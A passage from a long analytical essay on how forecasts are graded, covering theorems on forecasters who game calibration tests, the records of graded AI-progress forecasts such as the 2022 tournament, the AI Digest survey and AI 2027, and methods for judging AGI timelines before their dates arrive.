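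Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding the obstacles, but when he wrote, it offered little evidence on long horizons. Some of Tetlock's experts had made forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead, but only a few of the 10-year ones had come due when *Expert Political Judgment* came out in 2005. The book's "long-term" results were mostly for three to five years, though people often cite it as showing that expert forecasts are no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser also found that accuracy had declined less than he had assumed.

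The outcomes of the longer forecasts are now known. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) graded judgments that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The judgments covered two subjects that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and the location of national borders. Specialists beat experts from other fields on nuclear weapons, but not on borders.

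This is some of the best evidence that expertise can improve forecasts over 25 years, but it depends on very few events. The researchers recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Hundreds of probabilities from dozens of experts can't make up for a shortage of outcomes, because all the experts were forecasting the same history.

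### Passing a test without knowing anything

Game theorists have also studied forecasters who only want to pass the test rather than to be right. They found that an ignorant forecaster can often pass with a clever enough strategy.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing about the weather can become well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. No fixed rule can guarantee this. If an adversary controlled the weather, and made it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and kept it dry otherwise, the rule's forecasts would always be badly wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing some forecasts at random, so that the adversary can't know them in advance.

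A simplified version of the method shows why it works. The forecaster can say only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each value, they count the rainy days that followed that forecast and subtract the number it implied. The result can't be negative for 0% or positive for 100%. If it is exactly zero for some value, the forecaster uses that value. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring values where it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one.

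Suppose the tally is +3 for 40% and −3 for 50%. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between them.

| Weather | If the coin chose 40% | If the coin chose 50% | Average change in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Error grows by 0.6 | Error shrinks by 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Dry | Error shrinks by 0.4 | Error grows by 0.5 | +0.05 |

The error barely grows on average, whether or not it rains. The remaining 0.05 comes from the gap between 40% and 50%, and a finer scale makes it smaller. The forecaster becomes almost perfectly calibrated by correcting past errors, without knowing anything about tomorrow's weather.

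A stricter pass-or-fail test doesn't solve the problem if it ends after a fixed number of events and is fair to real experts. Fair here means that anyone who states the true probabilities has, say, at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Alvaro Sandroni proved in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that an ignorant forecaster can then also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever happens, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way.

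The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who wants to pass, and nature, which wants the forecaster to fail. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could simply copy them and would pass at least 95% of the time, because the test is fair to people who state the truth. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a game like this, a player who randomises well can do as well without seeing the opponent's strategy as with seeing it:

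$$\max_{\text{random mixes}}\;\min_{\text{outcomes}}\Pr(\text{pass}) \;=\; \min_{\text{true probabilities}}\;\max_{\text{forecasts}}\Pr(\text{pass}) \;\ge\; 0.95$$

So some random mix of forecasts must work against everything that nature could do.

A test with ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 1,024 ways. The events might be fair coin tosses, so someone who says 50% each time has to pass in at least 973 of those cases. An ignorant forecaster who always says 50% will therefore pass in nearly all of them, but might fail in the rest, for instance if all ten events happen. Choosing other forecasts some of the time gives the forecaster a chance of passing in those cases too, and the theorem guarantees that some mix of forecasts gives a high enough chance in every case.

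The result shows that passing a fair test is not, by itself, proof of knowledge, but it has two limits. It proves that a suitable mix exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. It also doesn't apply to tests that are unfair to some real experts, such as one that demands a Brier score below 0.20. Someone who correctly gives fair coins a 50% chance would fail that test, because they will always score 0.25.

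### Ways to catch an impostor

The most practical solution is to test forecasters against each other. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, provided their forecasts differ enough. For each forecaster, the grader multiplies the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred, then compares the two products.

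With the forecasts of 70% and 60%, every event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 7/6, and every event that doesn't multiplies them by 3/4. After 140 questions, 98 of which turn out yes, the odds are

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{6}\right)^{98}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{42} \approx 21$$

to 1. This is fewer than 340 questions because it describes a typical run of luck and assumes that one of the two is exactly right. An impostor can no longer rely on Sandroni's trick, because it isn't enough to look plausible when a rival who knows the truth is answering the same questions. But if both forecasters are ignorant, one of them will still win.

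A grader can also restrict the theories that experts may put forward. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers theories that enough data would pin down. The expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely, and the test then checks those predictions. For instance, an analyst might claim that the cost of a battery falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and promise to state the percentage after five years of data. Only real experts can pass this test. The minimax argument fails because a mixture of permitted theories may not be a permitted theory, so the impostor can't always copy nature's strategy. However, an expert whose correct theory isn't of the permitted kind can't take the test.

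The third approach relies on some answers being much harder to find than to check. Lance Fortnow and Vohra, in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), designed a test that an impostor could pass only by solving a very hard computational problem. For example, the outcomes might give the digits of a large number, then the digits of the two primes that multiply to make it. The grader checks the primes with one multiplication and fails anyone who gave them a very low probability. Someone who knows the true probabilities will almost never fail, because outcomes they consider very unlikely almost never happen. An impostor has to work out the primes from the large number before they appear. Sandroni's random mix still exists, but no one with an ordinary computer could calculate it in a reasonable time.

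This depends on factoring large numbers being hard. Nobody has published a fast general method for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that none exists. A large and reliable enough quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. If one were built, the grader could switch to another problem whose single answer is hard to find and easy to check. If P equals NP, no such problem exists and this defence would fail, though graders could still compare rival forecasters.

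## How graded AI forecasts have fared

Forecasters are easiest to compare when they answer the same questions at the same time. AI experts and superforecasters did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was about threats to humanity. Its 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

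### Four AI results that few people expected

Three of the resolved questions were about how well AI would score on written tests. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages. Another question was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

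| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. When the four probabilities in each column are multiplied together, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence in the experts' favor if the four results were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single outcome, the ratio falls to the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8.

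The experts may also have done better on AI because they were more optimistic about technology. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but on climate technology this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts.

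Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such algorithms. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm but not that it beat the trend algorithm. These results are averages over all topics, and an algorithm that assumed no change would have failed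 to predict the Olympiad gold medal.

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, through the platform Hypermind. He recalls in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the first year's results were far higher than the forecasters had thought likely, and that he and the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too. The first-year forecasts came due in the summer of 2022, so participants in the later tournament could have learned from them.

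The record on Metaculus is harder to interpret. In an analysis of its own AI questions, Metaculus reported that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines, and rejected a claim that a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions was close to chance. A score of 0.207 is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but no better than the score from the constant forecast of 29% on Bosse and colleagues' questions. Whether it is impressive therefore depends on how often the answer was "yes".

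### What 421 people expected of 2025

The people who took the 2025 AI Digest survey expected AI to advance quickly. Half thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030, while the median forecast in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. Epoch AI reports that most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI.

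The last column of the table shows the forecast change divided by the actual change. A figure below 1 means the forecasters expected too little change.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
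| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

Epoch AI considers the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate. Two were almost exactly right. The others look worse in the last column than as raw scores, because AI systems had already achieved much of each score when people made their forecasts.

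The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast before o3 was around 30% below the final result, and the median after o3 was around 10% too high. These errors partly cancelled out in the combined figure.

Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench partly because they expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that companies were training models specifically for this test and that scores tend to climb quickly towards the maximum. Epoch AI still finds these arguments reasonable and suggests that the shortfall may have been due to chance.

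Even the results needed some interpretation. Epoch AI first gave the final OSWorld score as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. A major update in July 2025 had also altered most of OSWorld's tasks. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems.

Revenue was the largest underestimate. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the correct total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so with the correct starting figure they would have forecast at most about $19 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains only a small part of the error.

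The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The organisers voided a fourth question, on persuasion. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The 30% forecast accounts for most of that score. Many respondents had correctly argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but OpenAI's criteria also covered giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

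Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 58% of the ranges for revenue and 87% of those for SWE-bench Verified. The figure for a single question mostly reflects how surprising that result was, so the average across all seven questions, about 77%, is a better guide to calibration. That is close to 80%, but seven outcomes from one year are a small sample. People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the benchmark results about equally well.

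### How to grade a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is harder to grade than a survey because it is a story. It describes month by month how AI might automate its own development, with AI fully automating coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy, and it includes many numbers, but it doesn't give a probability for each event, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

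AI 2027 includes a note, added later, explaining that its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, but that their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore thought events were more likely to run behind the scenario than ahead of it.

A story built from the most likely next steps also tends to move too fast. Suppose it has five steps, and each has a 75% chance of taking 6 months and a 25% chance of taking 18. Choosing the most likely duration for every step gives a total of 30 months, but the chance of finishing that quickly is only 24%. The most likely total is 42 months, with one delay, and the average is 45. Readers made this point in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from October 2025. One of AI-2027's creators replied that they hadn't simply chosen the most likely event at every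 stage, and had also aimed for a plausible overall course.

Two of them graded its 2025 predictions the following February. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated a pace multiplier for each of 15 numerical predictions. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. For a level that both the scenario and reality have reached, the idea is roughly

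$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the scenario took to reach the level}}{\text{time reality took to reach it}}$$

In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, about six months after publication. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland estimated that company valuations had grown at 44% of the scenario's pace.

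The overall grade depends on how the 15 multipliers are averaged.

| Method | Overall pace |
|---|---|
| Average over categories of prediction | 58–66% |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% |
| Median of single predictions | 84% |

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule, so counting every prediction equally raises the grade. If those seven averaged 95%, the other eight would need to average only about 58% for a mean of 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories, even though this lowered their own grade, and gave a headline figure of about 65%. They argued that the main uncertainty is what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power, and that graders can track abilities directly.

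The choice also affects the dates people infer. The scenario's rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 months by 0.84 moves the start to about May 2027, and dividing by 0.58 moves it to about April 2028. At 65%, the whole episode would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

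### When the starting point changes

One of the lowest marks, 17%, was for "AI software R&D uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The mark was low mainly because the graders had changed their minds about how much AI was helping in early 2025.

Suppose, for example, that in April 2025 the forecasters thought AI was making this research 20% faster, and predicted that the speedup would be 50% by the time of grading. They later decide that AI wasn't helping at all in April 2025 and that the current speedup is 25%. Measured from the corrected starting point, the speedup has risen 25 points, or 83% of the 30 points they predicted. But if they measure from their original 20%, it has risen only 5 points, or 17%.

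Kokotajlo made the same argument on Second Thoughts, writing that uplift had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. The 17% is therefore a misleading measure of that growth. But the scenario got the level of uplift badly wrong, and the level matters because it determines how much extra research the AI systems in the story can do.

Nobody can observe uplift directly, and Lifland called the figure an educated guess. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial with early-2025 coding tools and found that software developers took longer when they could use AI. In a later survey about newer tools, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed. Research as a whole speeds up by less than coding does, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

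A mistake in a graph made another grade ambiguous. METR measures AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. By February 2026, the horizon for an 80% success rate was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's underlying model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained the error. The second figure is the fairer grade for the forecast because readers in April 2025 saw the published curve, though the first is more useful for testing the model.

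Lifland and Kokotajlo also reviewed the scenario's text and judged most of it on track, including the description of AI agents as impressive but unreliable. They acknowledged that some passages were easy to predict, such as an account of how companies train models that was already true when they wrote it. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but they estimated the real lead among American companies at no more than two months.

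### Outside graders

*Checking in on AI-2027* graded the predictions more generously than Lifland and Kokotajlo did, concluding that those for August 2025 had come true in September, late "by weeks, not months". One prediction was that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The post judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82% at the end of September remarkably close, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo used an earlier model's 74.5% and called progress surprisingly slow.

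They used different deadlines and different kinds of score. The 82% came from having the model make many attempts and another system pick the best one. A commenter argued that such scores shouldn't count, and calculated that even if they did, progress would still be a third slower than predicted.

The same problem arose with OSWorld. The scenario predicted 65% on the original version of the test, but the post compared this with about 62% on a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified. One model had scored 28% on the original and 36% on the corrected version, while another had scored 38% and 31%, so scores on one version could not be converted to the other in any simple way.

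"Weeks late" and "25% slow" can also describe the same result. If a forecast made in early April for August comes true in September, it takes about five months instead of four, which is 80% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a two-year forecast would come true six months late, so a delay of a few weeks can matter more than it sounds.

The blog Second Thoughts was harsher. It argued that uplift was the most important part of the scenario, because everything after early 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development, and that the 65% average mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. Lifland and Kokotajlo persuaded the blogger to correct the description of the 17%, but the question of which predictions matter most remains, because an average is a poor guide to whether a scenario will continue if one part of it drives the rest.

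### The later grades

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their February post raising the estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a fuller update. It put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged, and again used 75% as the central figure.

The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that progress was catching up with the predictions. The group had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one on SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been disappointing, and its predictions of computing power for late 2025. It had also started estimating uplift separately for public and internal AI models.

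Actual revenue had passed the scenario's forecast by then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Its largest numerical error was in how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The AI Futures Project suspects that it chose a poor measure, because the survey it used showed no change from a year earlier even though AI seemed much more prominent.

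In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have been, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

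The new figure isn't comparable with the 75%, because it covers one measure at one company. METR also said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate wouldn't surprise it, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have been much less surprising given the model. Still, only months after Second Thoughts had described AI's effect on research as a weak spot in the scenario, the AI Futures Project thought that the real effect was ahead of the scenario's forecast.

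### Forecasts that came due in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer some of the same questions. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 with events up to October.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
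|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, on the curve he thinks scores follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

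Not every forecast was too low. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd considers that forecast right so far.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's agents produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. If that solution counts, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.86.

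The panel's median expert looks better, but only because of how the question was worded. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann results both seem to meet that description, so the forecast would score a respectable 0.16. But spreading the 60% evenly over the 15 years to 2040 gives only a 4% chance for the first year, which is when it happened. The score reflects the expert's belief that AI would succeed by 2040, but not how much too late the implied date was.

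Forecasts that attract attention have a different record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five settled by September, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 had come true. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. His estimate covers more recent forecasts than Hinton's. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't show how optimistic company leaders are in general, but they show that forecasters can still expect too much of AI.

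The 2026 AI Digest survey, which the AI Futures Project announced in January, covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Graders can't resolve all its questions until the year ends.

### Which mistakes recur

In Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and the expert panel, forecasters underestimated AI's test scores, particularly in mathematics. However, benchmark forecasts in the 2025 survey erred in both directions, and *AI 2027* overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Revenue forecasts were too low in the 2025 survey and among the panel's superforecasters, and the *AI 2027* forecast was also too low by 2026. The survey's respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated public concern, but the AI Futures Project was involved in both the survey and *AI 2027*, so these errors aren't independent evidence of a general mistake.

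People seem to have underestimated what AI could do and what its makers could earn, but forecasts that the wider economy would change little have held up so far. The errors don't suggest that experts are too cautious about technology in general, since forecasters in the same 2022 tournament overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture.

Grading forecasts early also makes forecasters look too pessimistic. A question about whether something will happen by 2035 can resolve "yes" at any time, but it usually can't resolve "no" until 2035. Suppose perfectly calibrated experts give each of 100 independent milestones a 50% chance of happening within ten years, with the same chance every year. After two years, about 13 milestones will have happened and no questions will have resolved "no". A grader who looked only at settled questions would find that all 13 events happened, though the experts had given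 each a 50% chance. Todd's comparison has some of this bias, since he wrote before the end of 2026 and milestones reached ahead of schedule are noticed first. The bias doesn't affect the 2025 survey, because all its questions came due at the same time.

The larger difficulty is that these forecasts cover the same few years and the same run of progress. If language models had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would probably have looked wise on all four AI questions in the tournament, and the experts would have looked too excited. Some forecasters may also have been reasonably unsure which trend would continue, as Todd was in early 2025. Someone who gives equal chances to a fast trend and a slow one will seem too cautious if the fast one continues, even if those odds were right.

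The record justifies distrusting anyone who assumed between 2021 and 2025 that AI's test scores would soon level off, but it is much weaker evidence that AI experts always expect too little. The experts who predicted in 1964 that there would be "high-IQ machines" by 2000 expected too much, as did the companies that promised driverless cars years before they arrived. To find out whether today's forecasters have a lasting bias, graders would need their forecasts for a period when AI progress slowed.

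## How to judge AI timelines before their dates arrive

Choosing between an AI timeline with a median of 2030 and one with a median of 2045 is itself a forecast, because the outcome isn't known yet. A reader who prefers the first is predicting that AI will probably reach the stated level within about four years, and often knows less about the subject than either forecaster.

Before the outcome is known, a reader can still look for contradictions between a forecaster's answers, errors in the data, and nearer-term events on which rival forecasters disagree.

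### What the current dates refer to

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that closed on 11 May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely it was that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it does happen, the median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

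The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Combining the two answers gives a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, and that chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, since the two medians may come from different people.

Other forecasters gave much earlier dates in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Two weeks after that article, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil and Kokotajlo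 disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself until it is more competent than any human expert.

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
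| Erdil | The same | 10–20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Different definitions don't explain why Patel's date is about 20 years earlier than the panel's. His definition requires AI to match the best experts in every field, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, as the panel's requires. The panel's question also requires a majority to agree that AGI has arrived, which might add a few years, but probably not 20. Timing may explain some of the gap, because the survey closed months before AI's results on the Millennium Prize problems and METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

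Elsewhere, definitions matter more. Erdil's 2040 and his 10–20% refer to different events, and so do the survey dates for HLMI and full automation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several other events that people forecast, including when AI takes over AI research, when it has some effect in the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A forecaster could reasonably put years between any two of these.

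### Short-range skill and long-range views

An obvious way to choose between forecasters is to trust those whose earlier forecasts were accurate. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the same people answered short-range questions and estimated risks up to 2100, so researchers could check whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower long-term estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found no consistent tendency either way. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

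This shows that choosing the most accurate forecasters wouldn't have settled the disagreement. We can't yet tell whether short-range skill is useful over longer periods, because nobody knows which of the long-range estimates were good.

A modest relationship could also have gone unnoticed. The accuracy scores came from only 38 questions, so they partly reflect luck, and luck weakens any correlation:

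$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If it were 25%, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. Even with all 169 participants, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large, positive or negative, about one time in 20.

The tournaments that first identified superforecasters tested a narrower skill. Their questions had to resolve soon, and experts had judged each event between 10% and 90% likely (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, *False Dichotomy Alert*, 2022). On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its rivals'. The researchers expect such programmes to help less as events become rarer, but say nobody knows at what point they stop helping. Most forecasters don't consider the arrival of AGI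 by 2045 a rare event. It differs from the tournament questions mainly because it is further away and has no close precedent.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. The results should show whether people who forecast well over three years also do well over eight, but Patel's date will have arrived by then.

Perhaps readers should trust people who work on AI instead. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, who later organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, and Kaj Sotala reported that AI experts and non-experts had made indistinguishable predictions about when AI would arrive, which suggested that the experts had no extra useful knowledge. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the result depended on a misread spreadsheet.

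The spreadsheet had no column for whether each person was an expert. It had eight columns for how people had reached their predictions, and one was "expert authority". This column seems to have covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition, as well as laypeople who relied on experts. It included 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts, and the other 33 matched the number they had attributed to non-experts. Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups because they had justified their predictions differently on different occasions. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

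Armstrong then compared the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. The difference doesn't show which group was right. AGI researchers may have expected AI sooner because they understood it better, or people who already thought AGI was near may have been more likely to work on it. Armstrong and Sotala had published their data, so Grace could find the mistake without waiting for AI to arrive.

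### Answers that have to fit together

A reader can also prove that some forecasts are wrong before their dates arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will automate all office work by 2035 and only a 30% chance that it will automate all accounting by then. Accounting is office work, so the second event must happen if the first does. Changing both answers to 35% would improve the forecaster's total Brier score whatever happens.

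| What happens by 2035 | Total score with 40% and 30% | Total score with 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates all office work | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| AI automates accounting but not all office work | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| AI automates neither | 0.250 | 0.245 |

Most real answers don't contradict each other so plainly. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group sceptical about the dangers of AI gave a median chance of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450. A group worried about AI gave a similar chance for 2100, 88%, but a displacement date of 2045. The sceptics' answers are logically compatible, since people could stay in charge of very capable machines for centuries. But anyone who holds this view needs to explain what would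 keep people in charge for so long, and the institute listed the gap as needing more research.

Consistency also applies to one person's answers over time. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it today, so

$$P_{\text{today}} = \text{the average of the values } P \text{ might have later}$$

This rule applies to the probability that an event happens by a fixed date, but not to the median year, which can move later just because time passes without the event happening.

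Forecasters who follow the rule also can't change their minds too much. Their uncertainty about a probability $p$ can be measured by $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%. On average, the sum of the squared changes in their forecasts should equal the fall in this uncertainty. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, then 10%, then 55%. The squared changes add up to about 0.21, but the uncertainty has risen by 0.09, from 0.16 to 0.25. One such sequence proves little, because real surprises happen. If most of a forecaster's questions showed the same pattern, that would be good evidence of overreaction, which readers could detect without knowing any outcomes.

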